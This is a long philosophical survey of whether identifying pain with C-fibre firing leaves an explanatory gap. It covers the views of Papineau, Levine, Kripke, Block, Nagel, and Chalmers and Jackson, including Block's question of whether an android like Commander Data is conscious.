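Finally, we can explain how the kind behaves. We can explain why water has no colour by showing that H2O has none. Papineau argues that, in the same way, if pain is C-fibre firing, we can explain why injury causes pain by explaining why it makes C-fibres fire, and we can explain why pain leads to avoidance by tracing what the firing causes. These explanations work regardless of how we came to know the identity.

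Papineau concludes that if we could fully persuade ourselves of the identity, we would see that it leaves nothing unexplained. He blames the lingering sense of mystery on our habit of thinking like dualists. This is a good challenge, because anyone who claims there is a gap should be able to say what is left unexplained. But a critic can point to the way pain feels, which Papineau leaves out when he describes the behaviour of pain only in terms of causes and effects.

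Papineau would reply that the feel is not a further fact about pain. In *Theories of Consciousness*, he insists that identity theorists don't deny that pain feels like something. He holds that the feeling is how it is for a person to have a certain physical property. If he is right, a question about the feel is again a question about the identity itself, the candidate he discussed least.

### Clark and Hardcastle

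Thomas Clark's *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), an early reply to Chalmers, uses the same idea. Like McLaughlin, Clark objects to the idea that brain processes give rise to experience, and he argues that Chalmers created the explanatory gap by assuming that they do. Clark proposes that experience is identical to certain functions, namely those that carry information and control behaviour. He recommends this identity as the simplest hypothesis to start from, though he does not think it is obvious, and claims that it already explains why the structure of our colour experience matches the organisation of the brain's colour system.

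Clark admits that a question seems to remain about why being a process of that kind should be identical to having an experience. He says this question has no answer and never will if we think of an experience as having an intrinsic character, independent of any causal role, because scientists explain things through causes and structure. But he doubts that experiences have such a character. He thinks an experience of red is the experience it is because of its place in a range of contrasting colours, so if everything were red, people would in effect see no colour. We can still ask the easier question of why some processes need the functions that operate when we are conscious. Short-term memory needs them, but a heartbeat doesn't, because it doesn't require us to represent a complex environment.

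Clark's reply goes well beyond the claim that a thing is itself. If identity alone were enough, he could have dismissed the remaining question in a sentence. Instead, he denies that experiences have the character people were asking about, so his reply is only as convincing as his account of colour. It seems less convincing for pain. A woman who had felt the same pain all her life, and nothing else, might not know there was anything to notice, but it doesn't follow that she would not hurt.

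Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, imagines a "water-mysterian" who accepts everything chemists tell her about water but still asks why it is H2O and not some quite different substance, XYZ. A "life-mysterian" accepts the biology but still asks about the aliveness of living things. Hardcastle thinks we have nothing useful to say to either of them, and that Chalmers is in the same position as they are. All three, she thinks, are convinced in advance that something will remain unexplained, and no amount of data will change their minds. In her view, people design explanations for an audience that shares their rules about what counts as an answer, so an explanation is not at fault if it fails to satisfy someone who rejects those rules.

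Hardcastle does not want to call the identity a brute fact. The few brute facts we accept, such as gravity, are very basic, and she finds it unlikely that a fact about the biology of some animals would be one of them. But if the identity depends on more basic facts, it is hard to see why asking how it does should be nonsense, as Kim thought. She also allows, with some hesitation, that we may find water unmysterious only because we can fit it into a large body of chemistry, and that we have no comparable framework for consciousness yet. If so, someone who asks why a brain state hurts is asking for something we don't yet have, and need not be as confused as the water-mysterian. Chalmers replied to Clark and Hardcastle that an identity ought to follow from the physical facts, as he thinks the one for water does.

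### Rayo on "just is" statements

Agustín Rayo has a more general account of how a "why" question can disappear, which concerns statements of the form "for A to be the case *just is* for B to be the case". Such a statement is true if there is no difference between the two sides. Rayo gives several examples in *Absolute Generality Reconsidered*. Susan's being a sibling just is her sharing a parent with someone else. For a glass to be full of water just is for it to be full of H2O. Physicalists say something similar about being in a mental state and being in a brain state. Rayo writes that once God had made it the case that Susan shared a parent with someone, God had nothing extra to do to make her a sibling. The relation is symmetric, so neither side is more fundamental.

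Rayo says in a later book that when we accept a statement like this, we close "a theoretical gap". *Outscoping and Discourse Threat* (Sider 2014) quotes his example. Suppose we accept that a gas's being hot just is its having high mean kinetic energy, meaning that its molecules move fast on average. Then we should not ask why a hot gas *also* has high mean kinetic energy, because asking presupposes a gap between the two that theory ought to fill. By the same reasoning, if for the cook to be in pain just is for her C-fibres to fire, we should not ask why she is also in pain when they fire. This holds whether we accepted the statement because of what the words mean, as with siblings, or because of a discovery, as with water.

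Rayo thinks that accepting such a statement leaves us with less to explain but also with fewer distinctions to work with. Neuroscientists who accepted the statement about pain, for example, could no longer treat C-fibre firing without pain as a possibility worth investigating. He thinks we should decide whether to accept a statement by asking whether doing so makes inquiry more fruitful.

Sider suggests that Rayo is separating reasons from explanations. We need a reason to believe that Twain was Clemens, but once we have one, we don't also need to explain why he was. Sider finds the parallel claim about "just is" statements intuitive in certain cases, but he wonders whether Rayo has done enough to support it, and whether any phrase that joins two sentences can remove the need for an explanation in this way. Also, someone who thinks that "why does it hurt?" is a good question will see losing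 it as a drawback rather than a benefit. Rayo's account makes clear what she would give up by accepting the statement about pain, but not whether she should accept it.

### An identity or a nature?

So far the question "why does this state feel like this?" has been treated as a request to explain an identity, but it may be a request for something else. In the passage Morris quotes, Levine says that when people seem to want an explanation of an identity, they really want either evidence for it or an account of how one thing can have two different properties. For example, a woman might marvel that the man in front of her is the little boy she met twenty years ago. She is wondering how the same person can be so different now, not why he is himself, and he can answer by telling her how he grew up.

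Fazekas finds a similar weakness in the Twain example. The historians' two lists matched event for event, so it was easy to see how there could be only one man. Superman and Clark Kent have very different abilities and never appear together, so someone who hears that they are the same person can reasonably ask how that could be true. Fazekas thinks that pain and its brain state are as different as Superman and Kent, but go together as reliably as the events in the lives of Twain and Clemens. We could convince a doubter that Kent is Superman by hiding her in his dressing room to watch him change. Nobody can watch a brain state turn into a feeling. But Fazekas adds that scientists often have to do without this kind of observation, since many of the identities they accept involve things that nobody can see.

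An identity theorist can agree that these questions about Superman and the grown-up boy are reasonable, because each concerns one man with two sets of features. But if the hurting is a physical property, the cook doesn't have two properties to reconcile. This is a good reply to someone who already accepts that the hurting is physical, but it does little to help someone understand how it could be.

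McGinn thinks that philosophers have misread the identity theory from the start. "Water is H2O" gives the *nature* of water, whereas "the evening star is the morning star" states only that two expressions pick out one thing. This, he says, is why we hardly ever say "H2O is water". So the theorist should say outright that the nature of pain is C-fibre firing, and McGinn expects most people to answer "No, it's not!" Neither point refutes the theory. We may put "water" first just because it is more familiar, and people's first reactions don't settle what pain is. But McGinn's reading suits the cook's question better than the Twain example does. Nobody asks why Twain was Clemens in order to find out what Twain was. When someone tells us the nature of a thing, we expect it to make sense of what we already knew, as molecules make sense of how water freezes and flows.

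Some physicalists hold that physical facts make mental facts obtain although the two are not identical. *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) argues that this leaves an explanatory gap, which these physicalists can close in only two ways. They can identify the mental with the physical after all, for instance pain with a brain state, or they can give a "real definition" of the mental that says, in terms a physicalist can accept, what it is to be in a mental state.

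But the cook may want to know what about C-fibre firing makes it hurt. Lewis and Clark can answer that it hurts because of the role it plays. Papineau has to say that nothing about the firing makes it hurt, because the firing and the hurting are the same thing. His answer is consistent and may be true, but someone could accept it and still complain that the cook learns much less about pain from it than she learns about water from chemistry.

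## The view that the explanatory gap remains even if the identity is true

The cook could accept that her pain is C-fibre firing and still feel that nobody had explained why the firing hurts. Joseph Levine thinks she would be right. He reached this view by revising Saul Kripke's argument against the identity theory.

### Kripke's argument

If pain is necessarily C-fibre firing, neither can occur without the other. Yet we seem able to imagine either one occurring alone, and an identity theorist has to explain why.

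Kripke thought it was easy to explain why heat without molecular motion seems possible. Suppose people on a distant planet feel exactly what we feel when they hold their hands to a stove, but something other than molecular motion produces the feeling. This case is possible, and it is what we are really imagining when we think we are imagining heat without molecular motion. But it isn't a case of heat, because "heat" is our word for what actually produces the feeling in us, which is molecular motion. For the same reason, a fire would still be hot if nobody were alive to feel it.

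This works because heat is one thing and the feeling of heat is another. For pain there is no such distinction. Someone might say that the person without C-fibres is not really in pain, but only in a state that feels to her exactly as pain feels. But then she is in agony, and agony is pain. Kripke's argument can therefore run as follows:

1. If pain is C-fibre firing, neither could exist without the other.
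2. It seems that each could exist without the other.
3. When something seems possible, it is possible, unless we can show that we have misdescribed what we are imagining.
4. We can show this for heat, but not for pain.
5. So pain could exist without C-fibre firing, and therefore it is not C-fibre firing.

Soames, in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, doubts that we misdescribe anything even in the case of heat. He holds that we perceive heat directly, by moving closer to the stove, just as he perceives his dog Lilly by looking at her. We don't define heat as the cause of a sensation we have noticed. When he imagines heat without molecular motion, he is imagining heat itself without a property it could not in fact lack. He can do this only because nobody can know without observation that heat has that property. An identity theorist can give the same account of pain, in which case the apparent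 possibility of pain without C-fibre firing shows only that the identity has to be discovered.

Soames finds a second argument in Kripke, about particular pains. This morning's headache, it seems, could not have existed without being a pain, but the nerve firing that went with it could have. A surgeon might have added "D-fibres" that counteract the effects of C-fibres, so that the same firing felt pleasant. If both claims are true, the headache and the firing are two things. Soames replies that if "pain" stands for whatever state plays pain's role, much as Lewis thought, then the headache could have existed without being a pain. But he is not entirely happy with this view. He imagines creatures that detect injury by something like pleasant music, which varies as our pains do and makes them act as we do when hurt. He doesn't know whether they would be in pain. He concludes that Kripke's arguments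 are inconclusive, not that Kripke was wrong.

### What Levine kept and what he dropped

Levine also rejects the third step. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993) traces it to Descartes, who thought that a sufficiently clear idea shows us how things really could be. Levine thinks our ideas may be as clear as we like and still not match what is possible. He also wants physicalism to be true because, if experiences were not physical, it would be very hard to understand how the cook's pain could make her pull her hand away.

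A physicalist could say that pain without C-fibre firing is conceivable but impossible. In his 1983 paper, Levine admits that this position is consistent, but he thinks the intuition that such pain is possible should still "bother us a lot". He argues that this kind of intuition is much harder to give up for pain than for heat because the identity for pain explains less than the identity for heat.

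Physics explains how the motion of molecules makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and some gases rise. Before anyone knew that heat was this motion, our notion of heat was just the notion of something that had these effects and produced certain sensations. Once we understand how molecules cause the effects, nothing about heat is left to explain except the sensations, which belong to the problem of pain, not heat. Identifying pain with C-fibre firing also explains a good deal, since it shows how injury leads to avoidance. But our notion of pain includes how pain feels, and Levine finds nothing in C-fibre firing that makes it fit this feeling better than another, so he says the identity makes the way pain feels "merely a brute fact".

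He makes the same point about colour. Let R be everything that happens in the eye and brain when someone looks at a ripe apple, and G everything that happens there when they look at a cucumber. The difference between R and G explains how they can sort apples from cucumbers. But it seems just as easy to imagine G, instead of R, occurring with the look that apples actually have. So the difference does not seem to explain why apples look the way they do rather than the way cucumbers do.

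Levine thinks the gap remains even if we identify pain with a functional state instead of something as crude as a nerve firing, and he borrows an example from Ned Block. In principle, the people of China could organise themselves so that the nation as a whole satisfied any functional description of pain, F, however complete. It seems possible that the nation would feel no pain. So we can ask why being in state F should hurt, just as we can ask why C-fibre firing should. The example will not persuade a follower of Lewis, who thinks that "pain" just means a state with the role F describes.

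The 1993 paper proposes a sharper test, on which a theory explains something only if, given the theory, we can no longer conceive of things being otherwise. We can conceive of something other than H2O looking and behaving like water. But Levine thinks we cannot conceive of H2O failing to behave like water, so long as the rest of chemistry stays the same. When the molecules move fast enough, the pressure of the escaping molecules equals the pressure of the atmosphere, and bubbles form and burst at the surface. Someone who follows this explanation cannot conceive of the liquid not boiling. With pain, we can conceive of pain without C-fibre firing, and we can also conceive of C-fibre firing without pain, even with all of neuroscience in place.

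Levine thinks pain without C-fibres seems possible because we have no explanation of why C-fibre activity feels like pain. He compares this to John Locke's view that the motions of particles have no intelligible connection to the sensations they produce, and that God attached one to the other and could have done it differently. As long as the connection between two things seems arbitrary, we can imagine one without the other, even though they may be inseparable.

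### Which facts may be brute

Levine himself raises the difficulty that explanations have to stop somewhere. The law of gravity explains why bodies fall, but it contains the gravitational constant G, which fixes how strong gravity is. As he understands it, physicists do not derive the value of G from anything more basic. This doesn't trouble him, so he asks why it should trouble him if the link between C-fibre firing and pain is equally basic.

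He admits that he cannot answer properly without a theory of what makes a thing intelligible. The best-known account of explanation at the time held that we explain an event by deducing it from laws and circumstances. This account did not help him, because we could deduce that the cook is in pain from the premises that her C-fibres are firing and that pain is C-fibre firing, without addressing his complaint. Still, he gives two reasons for treating pain differently from G.

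Levine gives two reasons for not accepting the identity as a brute fact, as we might accept the value of the gravitational constant, G. The first is that G concerns matter in general, whereas consciousness occurs only in highly organised physical systems, and Levine, like Hardcastle, would not expect a basic fact of nature to first appear there. He thinks materialism itself rules this out, because he takes it to imply that anything that cannot be described in the terms of fundamental physics must be made intelligible by a mechanism that can be. The second is that the gap explains the otherwise puzzling fact that identities involving experience still seem contingent when identities like that of heat with molecular motion do not.

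In *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, Seeger reports an objection to the first reason. Materialism is a claim about what exists, and it need not follow that people can explain everything that exists. This seems right. A materialist could believe that everything is physical and that some of it will always baffle us. But this doesn't much help someone who makes the tautology objection, since she claims that nothing here is baffling.

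A defender of the identity can better reply that an identity, unlike the value of the gravitational constant G, could not have been otherwise. Levine (1983) does not really address this reply, because he speaks of the identity as connecting two things and asks what makes the connection intelligible.

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, challenges the contrast between pain and chemistry by arguing that chemistry has explanatory gaps too. He argues that there is a gap between two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom and the H2O molecule, since it is a further claim that the atoms compose a whole. If so, a gap for pain need not count against physicalism. Still, hardly anyone is puzzled about how three bonded atoms could make up a molecule. If both cases contain a gap, we need to know why only the gap for pain bothers us, which is the question Levine started from.

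### Gappy identities

Levine's critics pressed the point that identities need no explanation. They also doubted that the word "water" has a definition from which anyone could deduce that water is H2O. According to Seeger, Levine changed his argument in the late 1990s to meet both criticisms, without announcing that he had done so. The new version appears most fully in his book *Purple Haze* (2001). He now says that chemists accept that water is H2O because it lets them explain so much else. Kostić (2011), in *The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation*, sets out Levine's example, which goes roughly as follows:

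1. H2O molecules with kinetic energy E exert vapour pressure P.
2. At sea level, molecules that exert pressure P escape rapidly into the air.
3. For a liquid to boil is for its molecules to escape rapidly into the air.
4. A temperature of 100°C is kinetic energy E.
5. Water is H2O.
6. So water boils at 100°C at sea level.

The fifth line takes us from H2O to water. If a student asks why she should believe it, her teacher can point to everything it explains and tell her more about how H2O behaves. At some point she has nothing left to ask. If she still insists on knowing what *makes* water H2O, Levine would not know what she was asking for. He also thinks there is no special mystery about why such truths are necessary. In the essays collected in *Quality and Content*, he writes that once we accept an identity, its necessity "comes along for free".

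For the cook, the corresponding explanation would be:

1. The cook's C-fibres are firing.
2. Pain is C-fibre firing.
3. So the cook is in pain.

This has the same form (Levine's own version concerns a reddish experience). But Levine thinks that however much physiology we add to the first line, it still makes sense to ask why the second is true. He calls an identity *gappy* if we can intelligibly ask for an explanation of it. "Pain is C-fibre firing" is gappy, unlike "water is H2O".

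If Levine is right, the tautology objection fails at its second step. He accepts that nobody can explain why a thing is itself, and he is willing to suppose that pain is C-fibre firing. But he denies that someone who asks why C-fibre firing feels like pain is asking why a thing is itself. If she were asking only that, the question should come to seem pointless once she accepted the identity, as it does for water. Since it doesn't, she must be asking for something else.

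Polcyn (2005), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, tries to say what would remain unexplained if pain were C-fibre firing. He grants that identities need no explanation, and that we might have all the evidence we could want for this one. We could then explain why the phrases "C-fibre firing" and "feels like this" pick out the same state by pointing out that the firing has the causes and effects of pain. But we could still ask why a state of that physical kind should fit the description "feels like this", or any description of a feel. Chemistry answers the matching question about water, but Polcyn thinks that nothing we could learn about C-fibres would answer it for pain.

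Papineau would reply that the feel is not a further fact about the firing, and that Polcyn has therefore returned to the question he agreed to drop. This reply is consistent, but it shows only that Polcyn's question has no answer if Papineau is right about the feel, not that the question was confused.

Michael Tye replies differently. He argues that only what can in principle be explained needs explaining, and that we can give physical explanations only of causal roles. Since we do not think of the feel of pain as a causal role, he concludes that nobody can explain it or needs to. Polcyn rightly finds this argument hasty, since we may have good reasons to want an explanation we will never get.

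#### Why should only some identities be gappy?

Levine has to argue that identifying pain with a brain state leaves an explanatory gap that identifying water with H2O does not, because his opponents deny this difference. In *Purple Haze* he explains it by a difference in our concepts. Our concept of water, or of a cat, is "thin": it picks the thing out but gives us almost no grasp of what it is, which scientists can then discover. Our concept of an experience is "thick". When someone thinks of her pain by how it feels, she has something quite definite in mind, and the experience itself is part of the thought. If she is told that the pain is the firing of some cells, she therefore has reason to ask how that could be.

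Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, replies with a counterexample. Orange is yellowish red. We can think of both sides of this identity by picturing the colours, so both concepts are thick, yet nobody finds the identity gappy, even when thinking of one side only in words. Levine could answer that anyone who attends to orange can see the yellow and the red in it, whereas the cook finds no cells by attending to her pain. This difference is real, but it means that having a thick concept is not enough to make an identity gappy, and Levine needs a further account of what does.

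Kostić thinks Levine has established only an "epistemic gap", meaning that we have two concepts and cannot reason from one to the other. To turn this into an explanatory gap, Levine has to assume that an identity is intelligible only if an analysis of our concepts makes it so, and Kostić sees no justification for this assumption. He uses Block's story about an absent-minded French teacher who shows a pupil a cat, says that it is a "chat", and later repeats this with the same cat. The pupil thinks there were two cats and forms two concepts, but there was only one cat, and it needed no second property to match the second concept. Kostić concludes that the identity of an experience with a brain state can be fully intelligible too.

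The example shows that two concepts need not stand for two properties. It's less clear that it makes the identity of pain with a brain state intelligible. The pupil thought of a cat both times, so when he learns that there was only one, he can easily see how. The cook's concepts of her pain and of the firing share no such element. But Kostić has identified a weakness in Levine's position. In 1983 Levine could say that heat leaves no gap because a causal role exhausts our notion of it. If he no longer thinks that the identity of water with H2O depends on an analysis of "water", he can't attribute the gap to our lack of such an analysis of "pain". Seeger suggests that Levine should have kept the older account, and that "water is H2O" leaves no gap precisely because we understand water as whatever plays a certain role. That would bring Levine closer to Chalmers and Jackson.

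Levine's definition of a gappy identity may also be too broad. In *Are Identities Unexplainable?*, Carrara and Azzano argue that some ordinary identities can be explained by principles that settle when two things of one kind are identical by appeal to things of another kind. For example, two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel, and it is natural to say that the direction of one line is the direction of the other *because* the lines are parallel. If so, this identity counts as gappy by Levine's definition, though there is nothing puzzling about it. The trouble with pain would then be that we cannot see what an explanation would look like, not merely that it makes sense to ask for one.

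Block, who rejects Levine's distinction, comes close to this position. He agrees with the tautology objection that if an experience is a brain state, nobody can explain why it is. But we can sometimes remove a puzzle by explaining how an identity *could* be true, that is, how two such different concepts could refer to the same thing. We can't yet do that for pain. Block compares us to physicists before Einstein, who could not have understood how mass and energy might be the same.

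### Nagel's missing concept

In *The Psychophysical Nexus*, Nagel (2002) thinks the mind depends on the brain too closely and in too much detail for the connection to be an accident. He proposes that the connection is necessary, and that each conscious state has both its feel and its physiology essentially. He doesn't count this as physicalism, because he thinks a physical description of the state leaves out half of what it is. Our present concepts don't allow us to see the connection, so we may need new ones.

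He gives an example from chemistry. People had long known that a fire soon goes out in a small airtight space, but their concepts of fire and air didn't explain why, and they could easily have imagined the fire burning on. Then chemists found that burning is rapid oxidation. The fire uses up the oxygen it needs, so it has to go out. With these better concepts, people could see why what had seemed conceivable was impossible.

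Some concepts rule things out in advance. We know without research that the number 379 has no parents. But Nagel thinks the concept of pain is more like the old concept of sound. Before anyone had thought of sound waves, the claim that sounds had tiny physical parts would have made no sense to people. The concept of sound did not exclude such parts, but it left no obvious place for them, and people could easily have mistaken this for excluding them. Nagel admits that pain is a harder case, since nobody had to find the *feel* of sound in the air.

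Nagel also has an answer to Kripke. Smoking a cigar, he seems able to imagine this same taste occurring while his brain is in a different state. But he uses his own experience to pick out the taste. If that experience is necessarily a certain brain state, then he has unknowingly picked out the brain state as well, and has not imagined one without the other. The exercise would seem the same to him whether or not the connection is necessary, so he cannot use it to find out. This is perhaps the best reason for rejecting the third step of Kripke's argument, because it explains why imagination should be unreliable in this particular case, rather than only pointing out that imagination can go wrong.

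According to Nagel, we lack a third concept, of something whose nature entails both the feel and the physiology. A word for the two together would not be enough, because the concept of a ham sandwich includes both ham and bread, but bread can exist without ham. He wants something more like the kinetic theory of gases. Heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure, and this once looked like a mere correlation. But the same agitation of molecules that makes up the higher temperature also pushes harder on the walls, so we cannot explain one without explaining the other. A theory of this kind for experience, which Nagel calls a "utopian dream", would also have to predict connections between mind and brain that nobody had yet noticed.

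On this view, the question of why C-fibre firing hurts has an answer, but we do not yet have the concepts to state it. Nagel concludes that we should not yet accept the identity theory: the causal evidence may tempt us to believe that mental events are physical, but "we really shouldn't believe it unless we can understand it". His earlier paper on bats was more lenient. It describes someone who knows nothing about insects, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and finds a butterfly weeks later. This person has reason to think that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, though he has no idea how. The earlier paper seems right that we can have good evidence for an identity we don't understand, and Levine thinks this is our situation with pain.

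### Which state is pain, and in which creatures?

But the lack of understanding may make the evidence harder to use. Suppose that pain is a physical state of some kind, and that in human beings it always occurs with C-fibre firing. In Lewis's hydraulic Martians, injury instead opens what Levine calls D-valves. The Martians are not in pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they are if pain is the broader state of having *either* C-fibres firing *or* D-valves opening. Everything we know about human pain fits both hypotheses equally well. The Martians' groans don't help, since we would expect them to groan in either case.

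Levine thinks that even if pain is identical to some physical state, we cannot find out which one. If we knew what made C-fibre firing hurt, we could look for the same thing in a creature that has valves instead of C-fibres. Similarly, a locksmith who understands how a key opens a lock can tell which other keys would open it, whatever they are made of. On his view, we are more like someone who has only noticed that one brass key works and can't tell whether the brass matters. Levine regards our inability to identify the state as a very undesirable consequence of materialism.

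Functionalists face this problem too, even if they point out that the Martians share our functional organisation. No creature will share it exactly, and Levine asks how close it has to be. If a rough likeness is enough, we have to worry about the nation of China, and about people who function alike but see colours differently. To deal with these cases, some functionalists say that the physical make-up of a state determines how it feels, but then they too need to know how much difference in make-up is too much.

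Sydney Shoemaker proposed a rule for excluding either-or states. If C-fibre firing alone explains the effects of pain in humans, then the broader either-or state is not a candidate for being pain. Levine replies that the rule assumes that causal role determines how a state feels, which is the point in dispute.

Anyone who uses the tautology objection against a particular question needs a particular identity. Suppose she says that it makes no sense to ask why C-fibre firing hurts, because C-fibre firing is pain. If there is equal reason to identify pain with the broader state, she has to justify choosing the narrower one. An explanation of why C-fibre firing hurts would have given her a reason for that choice.

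#### Commander Data

Block turns this difficulty into what he calls the "harder problem" of consciousness. His example is Commander Data, an android in the television series *Star Trek*, whom he supposes to be like us in every respect that common sense covers. For example, injury causes a state in Data that makes him moan and pull away, and the rest of his mental life resembles ours in the same way. But his brain is made of silicon chips, and the mechanisms behind his states share nothing with ours except properties also found in unrelated objects such as toasters.

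Data's behaviour gives us some reason to think that he is conscious, but Block thinks that other evidence could cancel this reason. Suppose we discovered a being in which the kind of process that regulates our pituitary gland played the role of pain, and whose other mental states all likewise matched processes that are unconscious in humans. We would then be much less confident that it felt anything. Block stipulates that Data is not like this. But Data's being made of something different does not justify believing that he feels nothing, so we have no good ground for either belief. We also have no conception of what such a ground would be, which is why Block calls the question of Data's consciousness "metainaccessible".

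Block argues that even if experiences help to cause our behaviour, we cannot infer that Data has them because he behaves as we do, since like effects can have different causes. He compares two computers that carry out identical computations, one electronic and the other worked by fluid in pipes. The fluid helps to cause the hydraulic computer's behaviour, but we cannot infer that there is fluid in the electronic one.

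He thinks the problem arises because a science of consciousness has to begin with creatures we already know to be conscious, namely ourselves and animals with similar nervous systems. Suppose scientists find that all human experience involves a certain kind of oscillation in the brain. If Data's chips oscillate in the same way, that would help settle whether he is conscious. If they don't, the scientists will not know whether they have discovered the nature of consciousness or only the nature of human consciousness. To find out, they would have to include Data in their studies, but to do that they would already need to know whether he was conscious. The same question arises for the octopus, though the case is less clear-cut because the octopus differs from us in both its functions and its nervous system.

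Block thinks the question may eventually be answered. It arises only for people who, like him, believe that experience is real and has no functional definition, and who also expect it to have a scientific nature. That expectation suggests that if Data shares no relevant physical property with us, he shares no experience either, while the belief that experience has no functional definition leaves open whether he does. Someone who defines pain by its role does not face the question, and Block allows that she may take this as a reason to prefer her view.

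Papineau offers another response in his 2002 book, where he argues that our concepts of experiences are vague. We apply the concept of pain to ourselves by how pain feels, and in us the firing of C-fibres and the broader functional state always occur together. So nothing in our use of the concept determines which of them it refers to. On this view, the hidden fact that Levine and Block were looking for doesn't exist. It is neither true nor false that Data is in pain, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

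If the identity theory is right and the feel of pain is just some physical or functional state, there is no reason to expect our ordinary concept of pain to pick out one such state precisely. But it is hard to believe that the concept is vague in this way. We can know how much hair a borderline bald man has and only have to decide whether to call him bald. When we wonder whether an octopus feels pain, we don't seem to be choosing a word. Even a faint pain is still a pain, and it seems that the octopus must either feel something or not. Papineau blames this conviction, too, on our habit of thinking like dualists. If he is right, biologists might learn everything about octopuses without settling whether they feel pain, and people would still have to decide how to treat them.

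## The view that an identity must follow from the physical facts

Papineau and Levine disagree about whether identifying pain with a brain state leaves anything unexplained, but both think the identity could be true even if nobody could deduce it. In his reply to his critics, Chalmers argues that such an identity would be unlike any other. He accuses Clark and Hardcastle of using identity as a "magic bullet", by observing that an experience and a brain process always occur together, declaring them identical, and treating the explanatory gap as closed. Elsewhere in science, he says, people have to justify an identity by showing how one thing comes to have all the features of the other. He thinks the first identity theorists understood this. Smart, for example, tried to show through his topic-neutral account of words for experiences that a brain process could have everything an experience requires.

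Clark complains that talk of experience "arising from" the brain creates the gap. Chalmers replies that he can drop the phrase and ask why certain physical systems are conscious. This question doesn't presuppose that there are two things, and he finds it just as pressing.

### Deriving water and genes

To earn an identity, on this view, is to show that it follows from the physical facts by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, describe what the reasoning would involve. Imagine a woman with unlimited memory and patience. She knows where every particle is, how it moves and which laws it obeys. Nothing in this description contains the word "water", but she has our concept of water. She also needs three further pieces of information. One is that the description is complete, so that there are no angels or other extras. Another is a "you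 are here" marker, which tells her who and when she is. The last is what everyone's experiences are like. She can then reason as follows:

1. In certain places the particles form H2O molecules, and these form large bodies that flow, freeze when they get cold enough and boil when they get hot enough.
2. Around here, bodies of this kind fill the lakes, fall from the clouds and come out of taps. They look clear to people, who drink them.
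3. If H2O does all this around here, then water is H2O.
4. So water is H2O.

The first step is only a change of scale, from particles to the larger things they make up. Only the third relies on her concept of water, and she can know it without doing an experiment. Nobody could carry out the whole derivation in practice, but Chalmers and Jackson claim only that it is possible in principle. They imagine a machine that stores the physical description, does the calculations and lets its user inspect any region of the world, including how things there would look. They think its user could easily find the water.

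Information about experiences is included because people recognise water partly by its look and taste. If the facts about experience don't follow from the physical facts, then strictly speaking the facts about water don't either. But Chalmers and Jackson hold that the facts about water would follow once the facts about experience were added.

The derivation for genes is shorter:

1. Organisms copy their DNA and pass the copies to their offspring, and differences in the DNA lead to differences in how the offspring develop.
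2. So DNA encodes and transmits hereditary characteristics.
3. Whatever does this carries genes.
4. So DNA carries genes.

Chalmers jokes that a geneticist doesn't need a "Genetic Identity Hypothesis" to get from the second line to the fourth, because the third line only states what "gene" means.

For pain, the corresponding derivation would be:

1. The hot pan damages the cook's skin, and her C-fibres fire.
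2. The firing makes her pull her hand away, swear and say that it hurts.
3. If C-fibre firing does all this, then it is pain.
4. So C-fibre firing is pain.

A follower of Lewis can accept the third line because he thinks it follows from what "pain" means. Someone who thinks the identity is a discovery denies that it follows from the meaning. She could replace the third line with "pain is C-fibre firing", but that is the identity she was supposed to derive. She could also start using "pain" to mean a certain brain process. Chalmers calls this cheating, since the geneticist doesn't need to do anything similar.

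Chalmers doesn't expect more neuroscience to help. Physical theories describe structures and how they change, and from such a description we can only deduce larger structures and what they do. This is enough to explain lakes and heredity. But if our concept of pain is not a concept of a structure or a function, we can't deduce from any physical description, however long, that anything hurts. This is a good argument, but Papineau could accept its conclusion, since he never claimed that anyone could derive the facts about pain. He disagrees with Chalmers about what follows if those facts can't be derived.

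### A law under another name

Suppose a dualist and an identity theorist both learn that people are in pain when and only when their C-fibres fire. The dualist infers that a basic law of nature connects the firing with the pain, and the identity theorist infers that the firing is the pain. Each can now infer from the state of a person's nerves that the person is in pain, but neither can deduce the law or the identity from anything more basic. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that the identity plays the same role in our explanations as the law, so it would let us infer pain from the physical facts but leave the explanatory gap open.

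Chalmers adds that this is how we recognise fundamental laws everywhere else. We explain complicated facts by simpler principles, and those by simpler ones still, until we reach one we cannot explain. He thinks the identity theorist wants all the explanatory benefits of a fundamental law without admitting that there is anything extra in the world, and that we should be suspicious of such a "free lunch".

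The comparison seems fair insofar as neither theorist can say why C-fibre firing goes with pain rather than with some other experience. But Chalmers and Jackson agree that the two theories differ about what exists, and this affects what they can explain. Papineau pointed out that an identity theorist can explain what the pain does by explaining what the firing does. The dualist must also explain how the pain can have any effect, or else say that it has none.

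Someone who makes the tautology objection would also reply that identities, unlike laws, don't have explanations. Chalmers and Jackson think this confuses two claims. Even if nothing makes a thing identical to itself, an identity statement can still follow from other truths, and they argue that it normally does, even in the case of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. If we know that a man whose parents called him Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and published it as "Mark Twain", and that our use of both names goes back to him, we can work out that Twain was Clemens. They imagine a sceptic who accepts all this about Clemens but insists that Mark Twain never existed. This sceptic isn't missing any fact and is only refusing to use a name. By contrast, someone who accepts everything a physiologist says about C-fibres and still wonders why their firing should hurt doesn't seem to be quibbling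 about a word.

### Zombies and Mary

So far the argument concerns what we can explain. Dualists go further and draw a conclusion about what exists. As Chalmers explains in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, several popular arguments for dualism begin with a gap in what we can know from the physical truths and infer a gap in the world. One of them concerns *zombies*, imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experience:

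1. We can conceive of a world that is physically just like ours but where nobody has any experience.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

The first premise is closely related to the failed derivation for pain. If facts about experience followed from the physical facts by reasoning alone, the description of a zombie world would contain a hidden contradiction. Chalmers thinks we cannot conceive of a physical duplicate of our world without genes, because the physical facts already imply that there are genes. He says God could have created our physical world without consciousness, and so had to do extra work to add it. Rayo applies the same image to identities, but argues that they leave God nothing extra to do.

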